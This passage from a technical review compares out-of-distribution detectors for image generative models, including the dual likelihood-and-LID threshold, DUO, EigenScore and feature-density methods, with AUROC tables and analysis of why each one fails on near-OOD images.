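| MNIST vs. Fashion-MNIST | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.224 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| MNIST vs. Omniglot | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.296 | 0.004 | 0.994 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs. MNIST | 0.912 | 0.970 | 0.781 | 0.075 | 0.995 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs. Omniglot | 0.959 | 0.992 | 0.388 | 0.001 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | 0.944 | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.883 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. CelebA | 0.648 | 0.630 | 0.553 | 0.716 | 0.887 |
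| SVHN vs. CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.326 | 0.120 | 0.948 |
| SVHN vs. CelebA | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.357 | 0.145 | 0.965 |

The dual threshold and reconstruction both average 0.931. The dual threshold scores higher on five tasks, two of them by only 0.001. It is clearly better on CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN, while reconstruction is clearly better on both tasks with a model trained on Fashion-MNIST.

Kamkari and colleagues write that their method outperforms all the fully unsupervised diffusion baselines that don't use outside data. Their own results show one exception, CIFAR-10 vs. CelebA, where the score norm reaches 0.716 and their dual threshold reaches 0.648. The score norm still isn't a good detector, because it scores 0.004 and 0.001 on the two Omniglot tasks, which means it separates the datasets almost perfectly but in the wrong order. *EigenScore* (2025) also lists the score norm and likelihood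 among the unreliable measures for diffusion models.

The normalized autoencoder has the highest average, 0.961, and its largest lead is on CIFAR-10 vs. CelebA, but the dual threshold with the diffusion model beats it on four tasks. Kamkari and colleagues claim in their abstract to match or surpass the state of the art for detectors built on the same models. Their results support this on average, although other methods do better on some tasks.

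### Comparison with newer detectors

Newer detectors probably do better overall. Javid and colleagues tested several on all 12 pairs formed from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. Their own detector, DUO, combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how much small changes in the image alter the network's internal features. *EigenScore* measures the diffusion model's uncertainty about the clean image behind a noisy one. Javid and colleagues did not test the dual threshold, but the 2024 results cover the same 12 pairs.

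| Detector | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs. CelebA | CelebA vs. SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | 0.90 | 0.986 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| EigenScore | 0.84 | 0.810 | 0.873 | 0.888 |
| Dual threshold, flow | 0.83 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.949 |
| Reconstruction | 0.82 | 0.944 | 0.642 | 0.992 |
| Dual threshold, diffusion | 0.81 | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.747 |

The rows come from different models and test procedures, so small differences mean little. For instance, likelihood scores 0.545 on CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN with the diffusion model in the 2026 comparison, but 0.064 with the 2024 diffusion model. The dual-threshold scores also benefit from thresholds chosen with OOD labels. DUO sets its weights using only in-distribution images, which makes its higher average more impressive.

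DUO is also much faster than the score-rank LID estimate. Javid and colleagues measured 0.28 seconds per image for DUO, while *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* reports 10.8 seconds for the score-rank estimate on one 32 by 32 colour image. At those speeds, 10,000 images would take about 47 minutes with DUO and 30 hours with the score-rank estimate, though the hardware may differ.

### What each threshold contributes

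Kamkari and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a method to see how much it matters. One used LID without likelihood, and the other kept two thresholds but replaced LID with the gradient norm. The table below adds a row for reversed likelihood, which rejects images whose likelihood is too high. Its AUROC is 1 minus that of ordinary likelihood.

| Measure | Fashion-MNIST vs. MNIST | MNIST vs. Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | SVHN vs. CIFAR-10 |
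|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: LID alone | 0.951 | 0.006 | 0.936 | 0.014 |
| Flow: reversed likelihood | 0.927 | 0.000 | 0.937 | 0.013 |
| Flow: likelihood and gradient norm | 0.516 | 0.983 | 0.722 | 0.962 |
| Flow: likelihood and LID | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion: LID alone | 0.912 | 0.004 | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| Diffusion: reversed likelihood | 0.760 | 0.004 | 0.936 | 0.004 |
| Diffusion: likelihood and score norm | 0.240 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.994 |
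| Diffusion: likelihood and LID | 0.912 | 0.996 | 0.944 | 0.996 |

On each of these four tasks, the dual threshold only matches the better of its two measures, so its benefit is that one method works in both directions.

The gradient norm is a poor substitute for LID. One likely reason is that the gradient is zero at the peak of a density, however narrow the peak is. An image in the middle of a thin region can therefore have a small gradient norm.

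LID alone scores almost the same as reversed likelihood in most columns, so the detector may not need LID. A simpler rule could use likelihood alone, accepting an image only if its likelihood lies between a lower and an upper limit. Scored with an optimal curve, this rule would do at least as well as the better of ordinary and reversed likelihood. Over the eight main tasks, it would average at least 0.90 with the flow and 0.91 with the diffusion model, close to the dual threshold's 0.91 and 0.93.

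Across the full set of tasks, most of the detector's improvement over plain likelihood comes from being able to choose, for each task, whether to reject high or low likelihoods. In the 24 cases where likelihood scores below 0.5, the dual threshold beats reversed likelihood 12 times and loses 12 times, with several near ties. LID helps most with the flow on EMNIST vs. Omniglot (0.824 against 0.611 for reversed likelihood) and with the diffusion model on Tiny ImageNet vs. SVHN (0.951 against 0.781). The dual threshold does worst relative to reversed likelihood with the diffusion model on CelebA vs. SVHN (0.747 against 0.913).

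In practice, making that choice requires knowing the OOD data. Serrà and colleagues tested a two-sided likelihood rule that doesn't need that knowledge. It measures how far each image's log-likelihood lies from the average. On CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN with Glow, the rule scored 0.845, while reversed likelihood would have scored 0.917. On CIFAR-10 vs. CelebA, it scored 0.458, below chance.

### Do the scores support the low-mass explanation?

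Kamkari and colleagues regard the detector's lead over plain likelihood as strong support for their geometric explanation of the paradox. The results confirm one of that explanation's predictions. If digits and house numbers have high density but little mass because the density around them extends in few directions, their estimated LID should be low, and it is low for both flows and diffusion models. The estimates could have been high, particularly since nobody adjusted them using OOD images.

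But the other explanations make the same prediction, because simple images also have low entropy and short codes. File size, which requires no generative model or geometry, separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN almost as well as LID does. Serrà and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.077 for a rule that rejects large files, so rejecting small files would score 0.923, compared with 0.936 and 0.944 for LID. Rejecting small files would also do poorly on faces, scoring only 0.586 on CIFAR-10 vs. CelebA.

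The LID estimates may partly measure the same thing as file size. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* found that the score-rank estimates for CIFAR-10 images have a rank correlation of 0.894 with PNG size, but on four synthetic mixtures of known dimensions, the estimator's concordance index was only 0.34, where 1 is a perfect ranking. These tests used the estimator's original settings rather than a cutoff calibrated with LPCA, so the detector's estimates may be better. Still, an estimator that follows file size more closely than dimension could produce good detection scores even if dimension did not cause the paradox.

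The correlation with file size was weaker for SVHN (0.573) and Fashion-MNIST (0.480), so the estimates for these datasets also reflect something else, which could be dimension or estimation error.

The diffusion result on CelebA vs. SVHN is harder to reconcile with the low-mass explanation. House numbers have a higher likelihood than faces in about 91% of comparisons, so we would expect them to have clearly lower LID. Yet LID alone can score no more than about 0.747 on this task. The LID estimates may be inaccurate, or house numbers may have little mass because their region is narrower in many directions without having fewer wide ones. In the second case, the explanation would still hold, but LID would be a poor way to detect the low mass. The same detector separates house numbers from the model's own generated faces with a score of 0.985, so part of the difficulty is that real faces have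 lower LID than generated ones.

Showing that LID contributes something specific would require comparing images that are equally simple by another measure. Kamkari and colleagues come closest to this with plots of likelihood against LID for the flows trained on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. Digits and clothing form clearly separate groups in these plots, although the two datasets overlap on each measure alone. LID therefore carries some information that likelihood does not. The paper makes no similar comparison with file size, so it does not show whether a house number would still have a lower LID than a photograph that compresses to the same size.

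## What happens when unfamiliar images are not simpler?

When unfamiliar images are about as complex as the training images, the dual-threshold detector does little better than guessing. It works only when OOD images have clearly lower density or dimension, and these images usually have neither. The table gives the AUROCs that Kamkari and colleagues report for five such tasks.

| Task | Flow, likelihood | Flow, dual | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, dual |
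|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| CIFAR-100 vs. CIFAR-10 | 0.490 | 0.491 | 0.470 | 0.504 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. Tiny ImageNet | 0.485 | 0.491 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| CIFAR-100 vs. Tiny ImageNet | 0.477 | 0.479 | 0.416 | 0.465 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs. EMNIST | 0.394 | 0.596 | 0.339 | 0.568 |

The first four are near-OOD tasks, where the OOD images resemble the training data in texture and complexity and differ mainly in content. The two CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of the same large collection of small web photographs. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 therefore has to distinguish, for example, pickup trucks from the heavy lorries in its training data.

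The scores below 0.5 are the most surprising, because the optimal curve can't do much worse than either measure alone. On CIFAR-10 vs. Tiny ImageNet with the diffusion model, both measures must therefore rank the images slightly the wrong way, and no choice of thresholds helps much. Tiny ImageNet images have a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs in about 55% of comparisons and a higher LID in at least 54%.

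LID alone can score no more than about 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST vs. EMNIST, even though this isn't a near-OOD task, so the letters don't have clearly lower LID than the clothes. Reversing the likelihood rule would do better here than the dual threshold, scoring 0.606 with the flow and 0.661 with the diffusion model.

### Why content barely affects the likelihood

The paradox itself shouldn't arise when the two kinds of image are equally complex. If the thread in the earlier Gaussian example were replaced with a second sheet of the same shape as the first, both sheets would have an LID of 2 and the same volume, and only their weights would differ. If the second sheet had a weight of one in a billion, its density would be a billion times lower, and likelihood would rank the two correctly.

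For photographs, this correct ranking is nearly useless. A factor of a billion is only about 30 bits, while a CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 10,600 bits under the 2018 Glow, and busy photographs take far more than plain ones. If the code lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,500 bits, or about half a bit per dimension, a 30-bit difference gives an AUROC of 0.506. An AUROC of 0.95 would require a difference of about 3,500 bits.

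Even if a model generated CIFAR-100-like images only once in a billion samples, its likelihood would fail to identify them. LID can't help either, because their low probability mass comes from low density rather than small volume. A detector for near-OOD images needs a score that varies less with the amount of detail in an image.

### Measuring the model's uncertainty

*EigenScore* gets much further than the dual threshold with a diffusion model trained on the same kind of data. Its score comes from the model's uncertainty about the clean image *x* behind a noisy one. For *x*ₜ = α*x* + βε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, this uncertainty has the covariance matrix

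$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \frac{\beta^2}{\alpha^2}\left(I + \beta^2\,\nabla^2 \log p_t(x_t)\right)$$

The matrix ∇² log *p*ₜ is the Jacobian of the score, which FLIPD and LHSD also use to estimate LID. For Gaussian data with α = 1 and β = *s*, the covariance has an eigenvalue of *s*²σ²/(σ² + *s*²) in a direction of width σ. The sum of the eigenvalues divided by *s*² is therefore exactly the LID at noise scale *s*.

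*EigenScore* uses the largest eigenvalues instead of the sum. These can't exceed *s*² for Gaussian data, but they can when a noisy image might have come from several quite different clean images. A count of directions doesn't capture this ambiguity, because it counts each direction once, however uncertain the model is along it.

Javid and colleagues' detector, DUO, measures something similar inside the network. It nudges a noisy image in 32 random directions and records how the activations of one intermediate layer respond. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of these responses.

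DUO chooses the layer without OOD images, using rotated and flipped copies of in-distribution images as stand-ins. It picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates these copies from the originals. The same copies help set the relative weight of sensitivity and reconstruction error.

Javid and colleagues compared DUO with several other diffusion-based detectors on near-OOD tasks. LMD masks parts of an image, fills them in with the diffusion model and uses LPIPS to compare the result with the original. GEPC checks whether transforming an image transforms its denoised version in the same way. DiffPath measures the shape of the path the diffusion model traces between an image and noise. The table also includes the dual threshold's scores, but these come from the 2024 experiments and aren't strictly comparable with the others.

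| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs. CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs. Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs. Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual threshold, diffusion | 0.560 | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.465 |
| Reconstruction | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.570 | 0.457 |
| LMD | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.592 | 0.558 |
| GEPC | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| DiffPath | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.899 | 0.755 |
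| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.952 | 0.855 |

DUO has the highest average, 0.835, against 0.794 for *EigenScore*. But DiffPath's results are a reason to distrust the Tiny ImageNet columns. DiffPath can't tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, yet it detects Tiny ImageNet almost perfectly. It is probably picking up traces left by shrinking the images from 64 by 64 pixels to 32 by 32, rather than their content. DUO and *EigenScore* also do better on Tiny ImageNet, so they may be benefiting from the same traces.

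The two CIFAR tasks are a cleaner test, and DUO and *EigenScore* perform about equally well on them. Their scores differ by at most 0.015, which is within the sampling error for a test with 500 images from each dataset. Both do much worse when the training set is CIFAR-100, perhaps because CIFAR-10 contains less that is new to a model trained on a hundred classes.

Neither *EigenScore* nor DUO is reliable everywhere. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CelebA as the unfamiliar data, *EigenScore* scores 0.427 and DUO scores 0.544, while the dual threshold with the diffusion model scores 0.663. The dual threshold also outperforms DUO when SVHN is the unfamiliar data, scoring 0.945 to DUO's 0.839. DUO does very well at higher resolution. It scores 0.999 at telling human faces from animal faces at 256 by 256 pixels, where *EigenScore* scores 0.532. With 64 by 64 ImageNet photographs as the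 training data, DUO scores 0.952 on SVHN and 0.813 on a dataset of textures.

### When reconstruction error ranks OOD images as more familiar

Reconstruction error has its own version of the likelihood paradox. Used alone, DUO's squared error scores 0.148 on CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN and 0.122 on CIFAR-100 vs. SVHN, which means the error is usually lower for the unfamiliar house numbers than for the familiar photographs.

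Javid and colleagues prove that this can happen even with a perfect denoiser. Let *P* be the training distribution and *D*_P the denoiser with the lowest possible squared error on it, and let *V*_P be that error. Define *D*_Q and *V*_Q in the same way for the OOD distribution *Q*. At any one noise level, the average error of *D*_P on OOD images minus its average error on training-type images is

$$\Delta = (V_Q - V_P) + \mathbb{E}_Q\,\|D_Q - D_P\|^2$$

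We can split the error of *D*_P on an OOD image into the error of *D*_Q and the difference between the two denoisers. The best denoiser outputs the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so the error of *D*_Q averages to zero for any given noisy image. When we square the sum and take the average, the cross term is therefore zero, leaving *V*_Q plus the average squared difference. Subtracting *V*_P gives the formula.

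The second term is never negative, so it can only raise the error on OOD images, which detection requires. The first term is negative when OOD images are easier to denoise. If they are easier by more than the mismatch between the denoisers, the ranking reverses.

A one-dimensional Gaussian example shows both terms. Let the training data have variance 1, the OOD data variance 0.25 and the noise variance 1. The best denoiser for the training data halves its input and has an average squared error of 0.5. The best denoiser for the OOD data multiplies its input by 0.2 and has an error of 0.2. The mismatch term is 0.3² × 1.25, or about 0.11. Therefore Δ = 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.11 = −0.19, so the OOD data look more familiar than the training data.

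The formula has the same form as the entropy identity for likelihood, with denoising difficulty in place of entropy. To check it on images, Javid and colleagues also used a denoiser trained on SVHN. On both reversed tasks, the mismatch term offset only 18% to 51% of the house numbers' advantage from being easier to denoise.

The formula may also explain why reconstruction does poorly on near-OOD images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs are about equally hard to denoise, so the first term is close to zero. The second is probably small too, because a denoiser for one dataset should work well on the other. DUO's reconstruction error alone scores 0.601 on CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100, while its sensitivity score alone reaches 0.861.

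A second theorem covers a case where the training and OOD data have exactly the same dimension. The training data lie on two parallel sheets, and the OOD data lie on a third sheet halfway between them, with the same spread. Heavy noise hides which sheet a training point came from, so the denoiser outputs a point near the middle. The OOD points are already there, so their reconstruction error is lower. But uncertainty about which sheet is right is greatest near the middle, so the largest eigenvalue of the covariance is higher there.

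This is a good argument for using uncertainty, though it applies to the output of an ideal denoiser. DUO measures an intermediate layer of a trained network, and Javid and colleagues accept that their analysis can't identify which layer will be informative.

### Densities of features

Another approach is to model features instead of pixels, because a pretrained encoder discards much of the fine detail that dominates the pixel likelihood. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a diffusion model on the feature vectors of a ResNet-18 image classifier and used its likelihood as the score. This method reached 0.869 on CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 and 0.731 on the reverse task.

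They also tried the Gaussian density of the noise vector alone, without the volume term, and got 0.885 and 0.722. The volume term therefore matters much less here than in the 2018 Glow.

The classifier had an advantage over the pixel models because it had learned from the training set's class labels. Its features therefore emphasise differences in content between classes.

EncMin2L, the detector Bhuyan proposed in May 2026, uses three encoders with different training. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, DINOv2 on images alone, and ResNet-50 to classify images. Separate diffusion models learn the density of each encoder's features, and the detector scores each image using the encoder whose features are most unusual for that image.

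The table shows how well the encoders perform separately and together. It also includes a much simpler method, which measures how far an image's DINOv2 features are from those of its nearest training images. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with blur, noise and similar damage.

| Task | CLIP | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 | EncMin2L | Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | 0.977 | 0.868 | 0.762 | 0.951 | 0.978 |
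| CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 | 0.841 | 0.964 | 0.770 | 0.942 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.907 | 0.569 | 0.981 | 0.963 | 0.867 |
| CIFAR-100 vs. CIFAR-10 | 0.706 | 0.923 | 0.627 | 0.892 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 vs. SVHN | 0.903 | 0.642 | 0.519 | 0.806 | 0.881 |

EncMin2L scores far higher than the dual threshold on both CIFAR tasks. Each encoder does poorly on some tasks, and combining them avoids the worst failures. But on CIFAR-100 vs. SVHN, EncMin2L scores 0.806, below CLIP alone and well below the dual threshold's 0.945.

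Bhuyan proves that, at any given cutoff, the combination catches at least as many OOD images as any single encoder. This doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC, because each extra encoder uses up some of the allowed false alarms, as each of the two thresholds does in the dual rule. On CIFAR-100 vs. SVHN, DINOv2 and ResNet-50 add false alarms but detect few house numbers.

The nearest-neighbour method beats EncMin2L on four of the five tasks without modelling a density. Most of the progress on near-OOD images therefore seems to come from the encoders, which bring in a lot of outside knowledge. Bhuyan stresses that EncMin2L uses no class labels, but this is true only of labels for the CIFAR images. CLIP was trained with captions, and a standard ResNet-50 with ImageNet's labels. Huge collections of web images almost certainly include house numbers, faces and the kinds of animals in CIFAR-100, so encoders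 trained on them face an easier problem than a pixel model trained on only 50,000 photographs.

Bhuyan's comparison uses the wrong scores for the dual threshold with CIFAR-100 as the training data. It lists 0.791 against CIFAR-10 and 0.902 against CelebA, which are Kamkari and colleagues' scores for telling the diffusion model's *generated* images from OOD images. For real test images, the scores are 0.504 and 0.663. The generated images differ from real photographs in both likelihood and LID, so telling the two apart doesn't require recognising what a photograph shows. With the right score, EncMin2L's lead on CIFAR-100 vs. CIFAR-10 is 0.388 instead of 0.101.

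The 0.945 that Bhuyan quotes for SVHN is a score on test images. It comes from LID, and likelihood alone scores 0.045 on this task. Bhuyan therefore can't be right to attribute the high score to CIFAR-100's richer content making pixel likelihood more sensitive to house numbers.

### Are detectors answering the right question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that the whole field measures substitutes for what users want to know, which is whether an image came from a different source than the training data. Detectors built on classifiers measure whether the classifier is unsure or whether the image's features are unusual. But a classifier trained on cats and dogs can be confident about an aeroplane if the image has features it uses to tell cats from dogs. The paper finds related limits in generative models, which measure whether an image is improbable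 under the model.

Bhuyan's tests show the problem with classifiers. One standard detector measures the distance between an image's features and the average features of each class. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, this detector scores 0.282 against CelebA, which means it usually rates faces as more typical of CIFAR-100 than CIFAR-100's own test images.

Järve and colleagues make the best case for scoring images by density. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score for telling *P* from *Q* is the ratio of their densities, *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). If the OOD data are spread uniformly, *q* is constant, so ranking images by *p* alone is optimal.

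The proof is correct, but its assumption that OOD data are uniformly distributed is very strong. Almost every image drawn uniformly from pixel space looks like random noise, which likelihood already detects well. Images of house numbers and pickup trucks are far from uniform in pixel space. Järve and colleagues suggest that one could always transform the space to make the OOD data uniform, and leave this to future work. But finding the right transformation would require knowing where the OOD data lie, which is not known in advance. Järve and colleagues also cite a proof by Fang and colleagues that no method can learn to detect every kind of OOD data from in-distribution data alone.

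The dual threshold is a better test than a likelihood threshold because low mass means the model would rarely produce anything like the image. But it still can't determine which differences matter to the user. CIFAR-10 excludes pickup trucks because of how people chose its classes, and a model trained without labels won't necessarily learn that boundary. Which damaged images matter also depends on the user's purpose. DINOv2 barely distinguishes the corrupted photographs from clean ones, which is a serious fault if the aim is to catch a failing camera but may be harmless if the classifier behind the detector still works on blurred images.

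### Untested models and data

Kamkari and colleagues tested the dual threshold only on images of 28 by 28 and 32 by 32 pixels. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values, 64 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The score-rank estimator's matrix would need about 155 gigabytes at ordinary precision, and decomposing it would take roughly 260,000 times as much computation as for a CIFAR-10 image, so a test at this size would probably need FLIPD or LHSD.

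There is also a gap in the evidence on latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed code and then decode it into an image. Kamkari and colleagues expect the method to work on these models and on VAEs, by estimating LID from the rank of a matrix such as the decoder's Jacobian. They also note that OOD detection is generally easier in a latent space, so a test would have to show that LID improves detection beyond what the latent space already provides.

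They consider energy-based models, such as the normalized autoencoder, a particularly promising extension. Such models give a density up to an unknown constant, which is enough to apply a likelihood threshold. But these models have no generator whose Jacobian one could examine, so measuring LID would need a different method.

The paper tests the dual threshold only on images. Text and DNA are sequences of discrete symbols, so one would have to convert them into continuous vectors before measuring their LID. On tabular data, likelihood alone rarely fails, so a second threshold has fewer errors to correct.

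DUO's results on simulated robots suggest that near-OOD data will be hard to detect outside images too. Javid and colleagues applied DUO to diffusion models that plan movements, and it detected random movements almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.997. But for models trained on movements of mixed skill, it had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.58 at detecting medium-skill movements, which closely resemble some of the training data.

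Kamkari and colleagues call for tests on a wider range of datasets and data types before anyone relies on the dual threshold as their only detector.
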